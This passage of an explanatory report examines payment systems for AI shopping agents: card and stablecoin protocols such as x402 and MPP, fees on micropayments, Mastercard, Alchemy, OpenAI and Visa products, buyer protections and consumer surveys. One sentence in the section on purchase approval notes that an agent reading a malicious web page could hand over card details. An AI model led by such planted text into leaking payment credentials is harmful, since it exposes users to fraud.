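Alchemy's main contribution to the September option is probably its connection to developers who build agents. It can deliver card details to their agents without taking part in moving the money.

The Block reported that AgentCard defaults to card payments. If the September option does the same, everyday orders run over Mastercard's network, and the agent uses the crypto wallet only when a seller wants another kind of payment.

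A blockchain could also be involved without the shop seeing it. Some cards, such as those from the unrelated startup Agentcard, draw on a stablecoin balance, but the shop still receives an ordinary card payment. Neither Mastercard nor Alchemy has said that the September card works this way.

Alchemy has its own reasons to want agents to carry wallets. In a panel discussion transcribed in Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce*, its chief technology officer, Guillaume Poncin, argued that crypto is "much better" for digital goods that arrive immediately, while people still need ordinary money for things like groceries. Alchemy itself sells such digital goods in the form of API requests, and one dollar buys thousands of them.

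Mastercard also separates the two markets. Christian Rau, its senior vice president for digital assets and blockchain, described them in November, according to EconoTimes' *Mastercard Executive Outlines Two Payment Flows for Agentic Commerce*. Purchases that an agent makes from a merchant for a consumer use stored credentials and build on existing e-commerce. Payments between agents could be tiny and frequent, and would serve uses that have not yet emerged. The September option belongs to the consumer market.

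### Why cards suit groceries but not a one-cent request

Card processors typically charge a merchant a percentage of each sale plus a fixed amount. ATXP's *Which Agent Payment Protocol Should I Actually Build On?*, a post from a vendor of agent payment tools, gives Stripe's standard fee as 2.9% plus 30 cents. The fee on a $40 grocery order would be $1.46. On a one-cent request for data, the fixed amount alone would be thirty times the price.

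| Purchase | Fee | Fee as a share of the price | What the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 grocery order | $1.46 | 3.65% | $38.54 |
| 50-cent news article | $0.31 | 63% | $0.19 |
| 1-cent data request | $0.30 | About 3,000% | Nothing, and it loses 29 cents |

Large merchants often negotiate lower fees, but even a fixed charge of five cents would be five times the price of the data. For payments from agents, Stripe's *Machine payments* sets a minimum of 50 cents by card and one cent in the stablecoin USDC.

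Many of the payments agents already make on blockchains are probably below the card minimum. OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reports 176 million transactions, which works out to an average of about 41 cents each. The card fee above would take roughly three quarters of a payment that size.

The cost comes from the number of payments, not their total. If an agent paid by card for each of 4,000 one-cent requests, the fees would be about $1,200 on $40 of data. If the seller added up the requests and charged the card once, the fee would be $1.46. Many online services already do this. The customer opens an account, saves a card and receives a monthly bill. But an agent may need only one weather report from a seller it will never use again, which hardly justifies opening an account.

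A stablecoin payment avoids the fixed card fee. ATXP says a transaction on x402, a payment system for agents, costs less than a cent. That makes a one-cent payment possible but not necessarily cheap, since a transaction cost of a fifth of a cent would still be 20% of the payment. When a request for data is priced at a fraction of a cent, a separate blockchain transaction for each request could cost more than the data. Several of the systems below therefore combine many small payments into one.

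### How an agent pays for a web request

Web servers answer each request with a numerical code. The best known is 404, for a page that does not exist. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and websites rarely used it until Coinbase built x402 around it. Stripe's *x402* describes the process, which for a weather report would go as follows:

1. The agent asks a server for the report.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
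3. The agent pays and repeats its request, with an authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that handles such payments for the seller, settles the payment on the blockchain.

The agent then gets its report without needing an account with the seller or an API key, the password-like code that normally identifies a paying customer.

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain project, developed the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which uses the same exchange of messages. Steve Kaliski, a Stripe engineer, demonstrated it at the event where Poncin spoke. He requested weather data for his ZIP code in New York, and the server returned a price of one cent in USDC and an address on Tempo. His software paid and repeated the request, and the server sent the data. He used a test network, so no real money changed hands.

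MPP also has sessions, which let a seller charge for use in fractions of a cent and settle later. This could help with prices like Alchemy's, which Poncin said most protocols did not support well. If a dollar buys 4,000 requests, each costs a fortieth of a cent, so the agent would have to make 40 requests to reach Stripe's one-cent minimum for settlement.

Mastercard's Jorn Lambert told Roberts that x402 is a messaging language that can handle credit cards, debit cards or stablecoins, but current products support fewer options. Stripe tells sellers that want card payments as well as stablecoins to add MPP, and Alchemy's tool for merchants offers x402 only with the cryptocurrencies USDC and ether. For now, an agent probably needs a crypto wallet to pay most x402 sellers, while MPP is the more practical way to pay by card.

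The two protocols are partly compatible. According to Alchemy's *x402 vs MPP*, software built for MPP can also pay existing x402 services. The core of MPP was then an Internet-Draft, a working document its developers had submitted to an internet standards body. It was not yet a standard, so details could change.

### How AgentPay lets a seller accept several protocols

A seller that wants business from every agent would have to build a separate connection for each protocol. Poncin told CoinDesk this was "not sustainable," as quoted in PYMNTS's *Alchemy Debuts Tool to Provide Interoperability for Agentic Payments*. Alchemy's AgentPay is meant to solve this by putting one web address in front of the seller's existing service.

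The seller sets its prices and chooses which payments to accept. Agents then send requests to the new address instead of the seller's own server. If a request arrives without a valid payment, AgentPay replies with code 402 and payment instructions. Once the agent pays, AgentPay forwards the request to the seller and returns the answer. It also produces a machine-readable list of what the seller offers, what each item costs and how to pay.

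The documentation from Alchemy in late November 2026 listed three ways to pay with real money, all of which required the seller to have a paid plan:

- x402, with USDC or ether
- MPP through Tempo, with tokens on that blockchain
- MPP through Stripe, with a card

When Alchemy launched the tool, it promised "One integration. Every protocol." It also named ACP, a checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, and a Google protocol that it called A2P, presumably AP2. Neither protocol is on the November list, so sellers should check whether AgentPay supports the agents they hope to serve.

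Alchemy's descriptions of what AgentPay does also differ. At launch, the company said the tool did not validate payments, but it later wrote in its documentation that AgentPay "negotiates and verifies payment". Alchemy may have added verification after the launch. Verification matters to sellers because a tool that accepted an invalid payment would give away their data for free.

AgentPay translates between protocols, so it will be less useful if the industry settles on one. Manik Surtani, chief technology officer of the Agentic AI Foundation, said on the panel with Poncin that competing protocols tend to become similar and then merge. Poncin, whose company would benefit if he is right, expected this to take longer than in other fields because agents can cope with many protocols at once.

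AgentPay is mainly for businesses that sell through an API. A shoe shop with an ordinary checkout page already accepts cards, so an agent with the September card can pay it without AgentPay.

### How Agent Pay for Machines works

Mastercard's service for tiny payments, Agent Pay for Machines, lets a business approve one budget and leave its agent to make many payments from it. Mastercard gives the example of a coffee shop that wants a website:

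1. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting. It presents the owner with a plan and an estimated budget.
2. The owner approves the plan, sets a spending limit and chooses a source of money, such as a card, a stablecoin wallet or a credit facility. The service records her authorisation in a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain.
3. The agent pays the suppliers with vouchers. A supplier can verify a voucher cryptographically without waiting for a blockchain transaction.
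4. Each supplier combines its transactions and submits them for settlement. It receives ordinary money or stablecoins, whichever it prefers.

If the agent ran 1,000 searches of a photo library at one cent each, the library could collect the 1,000 vouchers and submit a single claim for $10. At the card rate used above, the fee would be 59 cents for one $10 payment, compared with a total of about $300 for 1,000 one-cent payments. Mastercard does not appear to have published its fees for the service.

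The money in this system can move outside the blockchain. The coffee shop could fund the work with a card and the suppliers could take dollars, and the blockchain might then hold only the owner's permission. According to *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026), Mastercard chose a blockchain over a private database so that several parties could check whether an agent was following its instructions. Mastercard began with Polygon, Solana and Base, among others.

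These are public blockchains, so a supplier might be able to read the owner's spending limit, which AP2 hides from shops. Mastercard could prevent this by storing only a hash of the permission, but its public description does not cover this.

It is also unclear how the service keeps a running total when the agent issues vouchers off the blockchain. If $100 of the budget remains, an agent might give $80 vouchers to two suppliers at almost the same moment, and each voucher would fit the budget on its own. Because Mastercard promises both to enforce spending limits and to guarantee settlement, it must either track the remaining budget centrally or have some way to cover the excess.

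### The October demonstration and who has access

Mastercard showed the service at work in October in its *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). Roberts describes a company video from the same month in which the owner of a granola bar business gives her agent $400 to create and run a social media campaign. The budget has to cover advertising on a platform such as TikTok or Instagram, as well as images, music and a script. Roberts says the agent does in minutes work that would once have taken the owner hours.

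The example shows why one budget might need to cover payments of very different sizes. An ordinary card could handle the advertising, which probably costs the most. Small payments suit the images and music better, especially if the agent buys them piece by piece. But a promotional video is weak evidence of reliability, because it can't show how often an agent buys music that doesn't suit the campaign, or whether the owner can get her money back.

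Roberts reports that Mastercard built the tool on x402. The service may also work with MPP, since a Tempo executive said at the June launch that the companies were working on compatibility.

Access still appears to be limited. Mastercard's page for the service has no public sign-up, and the company tells interested businesses to contact their Mastercard representative. At the launch, Mastercard said it was working with partners to test the most important uses and agree on common rules. Lambert told Weiss that he did not expect the service to be a "huge revenue driver" in the following year.

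Alchemy's part in Agent Pay for Machines is uncertain. Mastercard lists it among the "initial participants and supporters", which could mean anything from building part of the system to endorsing it. Some companies on the list described a specific job; for example, Turnkey said it would provide wallets and Tempo stablecoin settlement. Joe Lau, Alchemy's co-founder and president, instead predicted an economy in which machines constantly pay each other for things "too small to bother a human with". Alchemy's main business is providing connections to blockchains, so it could supply them for the blockchains that hold the permissions, but neither it nor Mastercard has said so.

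No public evidence shows that the September option uses Agent Pay for Machines. Someone whose agent orders shoes with the September card would not need vouchers or a smart contract. AgentPay is also separate, and its November documentation did not list Mastercard's service as a payment method. The two might still work together through x402.

### What buyers give up outside the card networks

According to a comparison by xpay, a payments vendor, stablecoin payments under x402 are final, while users can dispute card payments made under MPP through the card network. A user's protection therefore depends more on whether the agent pays by card or stablecoin than on the protocol.

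A seller can still choose to return the money, and Stripe provides a refund function for machine payments. MPP's developers say on mpp.dev that their design lets them add features such as disputes gradually.

This hardly matters for a single one-cent request, because nobody would spend time disputing it. But a faulty agent that made 50 one-cent requests a second would spend $30 a minute, or $1,800 an hour, and every payment would be well under any sensible limit per purchase. The user would need a cap on total spending or a wallet with little money in it. BlindPay, another payments vendor, makes a related criticism of AP2, ACP and x402, saying that they confirm an agent had permission to buy but do not reconcile this with what it spent.

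Mastercard's settlement guarantee assures suppliers that they will be paid, but it does not help the coffee shop's owner get a refund if the new photographs are unusable. Mastercard has not published dispute rules for the service.

Consumers who pay from a crypto wallet may also have nobody to complain to. A cardholder can ask her card issuer to investigate, but someone who holds the keys to her own wallet has no issuer. The OECD's entry on agents' crypto payments mentions experts' warnings about gaps in regulation.

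Cards also work in far more places. In the June press release reprinted by SalesTechStar, Alchemy described agent payment protocols as "in early adoption". Stripe offers stablecoin payments to businesses in every US state except New York, and businesses elsewhere have to email the company.

A developer whose agent buys thousands of pieces of data may reasonably accept these drawbacks, because card fees make such small payments too expensive. A grocery shopper has much less reason to. If she paid for a $40 order with stablecoins, she would give up her chargeback rights, and the shop would keep the $1.46 saved on the card fee unless it lowered its price.

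## Who wants this and who competes to provide it

If an agent buys someone's groceries, a card is probably the best way for it to pay. But surveys suggest that most people don't want an agent to pay for them. Many companies are building payment products for agents anyway, and most of the consumer products ask the shopper to approve each purchase.

### What shoppers say they want

On 16 September 2026, the day before Alchemy announced the option with Mastercard, the payment software company ACI Worldwide published a survey of more than 3,300 US and UK consumers. *Consumers trust AI to advise, but don’t consent to it purchasing* (Vartabedian, 2026) reports that, among those who buy fashion items, just 7% would let an AI assistant make purchases under conditions set in advance without their approval. More than half were uncomfortable with AI buying on their behalf.

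The 7% figure matters because the survey question closely matches what the September option offers. However, Sataua doesn't give the survey's dates and only paraphrases the question, so it is hard to know whether people had a $20 T-shirt or a $400 coat in mind. Clothes may also be an unusually hard case, since fit and taste are difficult to put into instructions.

The same shoppers were more interested in help with searching. Price-drop alerts and comparisons across retailers were the most popular features, each chosen by 35% of respondents, while 18% chose personalised product suggestions.

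ACI has a commercial interest in the subject. It concluded in its press release that merchants must build confidence in shopping by agents, and merchants are among the customers for payment software. But because ACI hopes to sell tools for agent payments, it has little reason to understate demand for them.

An independent survey of online adults in the US, UK and Canada, conducted in April by the research firm Forrester, found similar reluctance. *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing a purchase and paying autonomously, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. The public summary doesn't give the sample size.

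This result is awkward for Mastercard and Alchemy, whose main safeguards are a spending cap and a list of permitted retailers. Forrester's respondents worried about losing control, errors and who would pay for them, the agent's judgement, and their data. A cap limits the size of a loss but does little about the other concerns. Some respondents were happy to let an agent fill a shopping cart by itself, but the few who would let it pay mostly meant routine or cheap purchases.

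In a separate YouGov poll of 2,080 UK adults for ACI, described by IBS Intelligence, 19% trusted AI assistants to follow rules when making everyday purchasing decisions, while 55% trusted a human expert or adviser. Glenbrook's *Six in Ten UK Consumers Would Stop Using an AI Shopping Agent* adds that 69% did not trust AI even when it followed rules they had set, so better enforcement of the rules would not be enough for them.

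### How much agents actually buy

People often say they would never use a product and later use it every day, so sales would be better evidence of demand than surveys. But companies have published very little about sales.

The only public growth figure for AgentCard is the rise in purchases of about 70% that its email supplier reported after inboxes were added. Perera gives no starting number or period, so purchases could have risen from 100 to 170 or from a million to 1.7 million. The figure is also weak evidence that shoppers want the product, because an inbox lets agents complete purchases that would previously have failed. Some of the transactions may have been developers' tests.

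Mastercard does not appear to have published how many transactions AI agents have made on its network or what they were worth. Its chief executive, Michael Miebach, told analysts in October 2025 that the first agent transaction had taken place on the network that quarter, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). In its review of the second quarter of 2026, Mastercard (2026) referred to "live agentic commerce transactions around the world".

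Agents' crypto payments are better documented, but they average about 41 cents, so few of them can have been for clothes or groceries.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. By March 2026 it had shifted to a redesigned way to find and compare products, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). The shift seems to suggest that people want help with searching more than with paying, but merchants also considered Instant Checkout's fee of 4% of each sale too expensive, as Fortune (2026) reported. If few shops took part, shoppers had little chance to show whether they wanted to buy this way.

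### What each company stands to gain

The companies involved in a purchase want different things from agents. In the earlier example of a $100 coat, the issuer kept $1.80 and the shop received $97.50.

Mastercard's first priority is to keep the purchase on a card. A person usually pays with whatever card she has saved, but an agent has no such habit. If a seller offered a discount for using a bank transfer or a stablecoin, the agent could switch, and Mastercard would lose its fee. Mastercard could also profit from some of the problems that agents cause, because it sells services such as fraud protection and dispute resolution to banks and merchants. In July, it told investors that agents would increase demand for these services, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy* (2026).

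Issuers want their own card to remain the default. Today, a bank that persuades a customer to save its card at a shop may collect interchange on her purchases there for years. An agent could choose a card for each purchase. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026) suggests that AI could recommend one based on its benefits and offers, the credit available and the customer's finances. If another card gives 5% back on coats and the agent picks it, the first bank loses its $1.80 in interchange. The customer would gain, but banks might have to compete for each sale with better offers.

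The consultancy Bain argues that if technology companies such as Google and Apple become the usual way to shop through an agent, they will put pressure on banks' profits, as they did with their phone wallets. Banks may want agents to use their cards, but Global News reports that they also worry about fraud claims from customers whose agents have done so.

Merchants could gain customers who would never have found their websites, but they may lose contact with those customers. Someone shopping for a coat on a clothes shop's website may notice a scarf, join the mailing list or see an advertisement paid for by another brand. An agent sent to buy one coat will probably ignore all three. Merchants may also have to pay an extra fee. If a 4% charge like Instant Checkout's were added to the usual card costs, the shop would receive $93.50 for a $100 coat, and the AI company would earn more than twice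 as much from the sale as the bank that issued the card.

Some large companies have decided to block or restrict agents. Amazon moved almost immediately to block Meta's shopping agent, Muse, and United Airlines announced restrictions on agents in November (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). United's policy also covers agents that reach it through travel agencies and other intermediaries.

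The purchase is the most valuable part of shopping for AI companies. Many people already ask ChatGPT what to buy, but if they leave to pay elsewhere, OpenAI may earn nothing from the sale. OpenAI's November product, ChatGPT Wallet, keeps them in ChatGPT until they have paid. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases for now. After the complaints about Instant Checkout, this gives merchants less reason to refuse the wallet. OpenAI could charge them later, once they depend on the sales.

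OpenAI has tried to reassure merchants in other ways too. With ChatGPT Wallet, merchants keep control of prices, delivery, returns and customer service, and deal directly with customers, according to Newsroom America. But when Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership in June, Visa said agents would be able to use cards only at merchants that OpenAI had approved, Global News reports. An AI company that decides where agents may shop has a great deal of power over merchants, even if it charges them nothing and lets them set the terms of sale.

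### Who approves a purchase in rival products

The table compares the September option with products that do a similar job.

| Product | Who approves a purchase | What the agent pays with |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard and Alchemy's option | The user, either each time or through limits set in advance | A virtual card, probably an agentic token |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The user, each time in the early rollout | A card token tied to one agent |
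| Stripe's Link wallet | The user gives the agent access to the wallet, and the agent requests a card for each purchase | A one-time card number |
| Meta's Muse | The user, each time | Not specified in Sataua's article |
| OpenAI's Dots, with ChatGPT Wallet | The user, each time, with a check such as Face ID | A token that the card network issues after approval |
| Business cards from Mercury and Corpay | The company decides which agents may use or create cards | A new virtual card |

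The September option differs from the other consumer products because it lets the user turn approval off. Muse can search for products and go through a checkout, but it leaves the final decision to the user. Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, must do the same when they pay with ChatGPT Wallet.

With ChatGPT Wallet, the card network also issues the token only after the user has approved the purchase, so an agent that reads a malicious web page beforehand has no card details to give away. In the September option, an agent that can buy without asking must be able to get a working credential without the user's approval. The cap and the retailer list then have to provide the protection that approval would have given.

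Visa and OpenAI first described something closer to the September option. Under their June plans, users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, and agents could "eventually" buy without a manual checkout each time, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* gives the example of a user who asks for wireless headphones under $150 and lets the agent complete the purchase. When ChatGPT Wallet launched five months later, every purchase needed a security check. OpenAI may have concluded that users wanted this, or may just have been careful with a new product. It still expects users to eventually let agents handle whole purchases, within limits on spending, categories or dates.

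If agents start to buy things without approval in large numbers, they may well do it first for businesses, buying software subscriptions and advertising. Companies already give employees cards with limits and check the spending afterwards, so a limited card for an agent is a smaller change for them than for a household. Employees also aren't spending their own money. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, offers cards for agents as well. Alchemy could benefit from business demand because its customers are developers, many of whom build agents for companies.

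OpenAI could become a more direct rival to Alchemy. ChatGPT Wallet began with Dots, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) also presents it as a payment method for agents in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool. A developer whose agent runs on OpenAI's products might have less need for a separate card from Alchemy. Alchemy's advantage is that AgentCard works with models from any provider.

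### Mastercard's partnership with OpenAI

OpenAI's wallet threatens Mastercard less than Alchemy, because Mastercard helped build it. Around the time of its results in late October, Mastercard disclosed a broad partnership with OpenAI. Miebach said the partnership included Agent Pay and "goes well beyond" that, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). As the title indicates, Mastercard also partnered with Tencent, the Chinese technology company.

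OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November, first for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, one of its more expensive plans. Sherri Haymond, a Mastercard executive, said at the launch that an agent's purchase "should strengthen, not bypass, the trust built into payments".

Mastercard's deal with OpenAI is probably worth more to it than the one with Alchemy. OpenAI reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many of them already use it to decide what to buy. Alchemy has to reach shoppers through developers, whose agents may each have only a few users. But the two deals don't conflict. Mastercard earns money when a purchase runs over its network, whichever company built the agent, so it has good reason to work with as many of these companies as it can.

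OpenAI has the same reason to work with every network, since a wallet that didn't accept Visa or Mastercard would exclude a large share of its users. Neither card network has an exclusive partnership with the leading AI company. Visa's partnership became public more than four months before Mastercard's, but both companies' cards worked in ChatGPT Wallet from the first day.

### The race to set standards

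Phil Bruno, ACI's chief strategy and growth officer, told Sataua that the networks were in "a land grab for infrastructure standards". He argued that if they set the standards for shopping by agents, they could keep that commerce in their own environments for decades.

Mastercard has published Verifiable Intent and keeps a registry of AI agents, and Visa has a scheme for recognising them. Google, Coinbase, Stripe and OpenAI have each released or helped to develop a protocol. Payment standards tend to last because every shop, bank and processor has to adapt to them, and few want to do that work twice. A network whose format becomes the standard can also shape the rules on fees, evidence and disputes.

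The competition between Mastercard and Visa is less fierce than "land grab" suggests. Both use Web Bot Auth to identify agents. Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect can carry payments from competitors' cards, and ChatGPT Wallet accepts cards from three networks. Standards bodies such as EMVCo and the FIDO Alliance are also working on common rules. Both networks benefit if agents pay by card rather than by other means, and they can work together toward that.

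*How Mastercard plans to compete in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) describes banks, fintechs and card networks as competing for a share of the revenue from agents. Miebach says Mastercard already has the tools and new products it needs. That may be true of the technology, but Mastercard can't make people use it.

### Will shoppers give up the final click?

Mastercard told Sataua that AI was a transformational technology and that it was "a matter of when, not if, people use it". In the October interview with PYMNTS, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, said he expects people to gain confidence in agents by using them. They may allow an agent more freedom after it has followed their preferences over repeated purchases, though he doesn't expect them to give agents unrestricted authority.

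There is a reasonable case for this. Most people who answer these surveys have probably never let an agent pay for anything, so they are judging a product they haven't used. The September option also lets them start cautiously. The woman who wants a coat could approve every purchase for three months, then let the agent reorder washing powder without asking while still approving any clothes herself.

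The popularity of price-drop alerts also supports Mastercard's case. Someone who asks for an alert when a coat falls below $100 has already chosen the coat and the price. If the sale starts at three in the morning and her size sells out by breakfast, the alert is useless, but an agent with permission to pay would have bought the coat. Delegation is most useful in cases like this, where the shopper knows exactly what she wants but can't buy it at the right moment.

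Dan Coates, ACI's product management director, takes the opposite view. "We want to be the ones to make that final click," he told Sataua. For some people, buying is the enjoyable part, and Sataua suggests that checkout can be the reward for hours of browsing. These shoppers don't need an agent to do it for them.

A more practical objection to full delegation is that approving a purchase takes little effort. Once an agent has found the coat, filled in the form and prepared the payment, the user only has to read a summary and touch a fingerprint sensor. Skipping that step saves her perhaps ten seconds. But if the agent has chosen the wrong coat, she could lose $100 that she may not be able to recover from her bank.

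The YouGov results also cast doubt on the idea that trust will grow with each purchase, because six in ten respondents said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake. If an agent got one order in 50 wrong, a customer who bought through it every week would have about a 65% chance of at least one wrong order in the first year. If six in ten of the customers who experienced a mistake then left, the service would lose nearly 40% of its weekly customers within that year. The error rate is hypothetical, and people who say they would leave might stay if they got a quick refund. Even so, an agent would need to be very reliable for trust to grow with use.

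Forrester's comparison with Apple Pay suggests that even a successful payment product can spread slowly. Apple Pay was fast, convenient and more secure than a plastic card, and the pandemic encouraged contactless payment. Yet it took more than a decade for one in four of the US online adults surveyed to report using it in the previous three months. Adopting Apple Pay was also a much smaller step for users, who still chose every item themselves. But its use did grow, and a low starting figure like ACI's 7% doesn't rule out a large market later.

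Mastercard's "when, not if" prediction is hard to test because people already use AI to shop, so it could come true without anyone letting an agent pay unsupervised. There is little public evidence so far for the narrower claim that shoppers will stop approving purchases once they have some experience. Surveys suggest the opposite, and companies with a strong incentive to make buying effortless still have shoppers confirm purchases in their own products. The most useful figure would be the share of cardholders who start by approving each purchase and later turn approval off, which neither Mastercard nor Alchemy has published.
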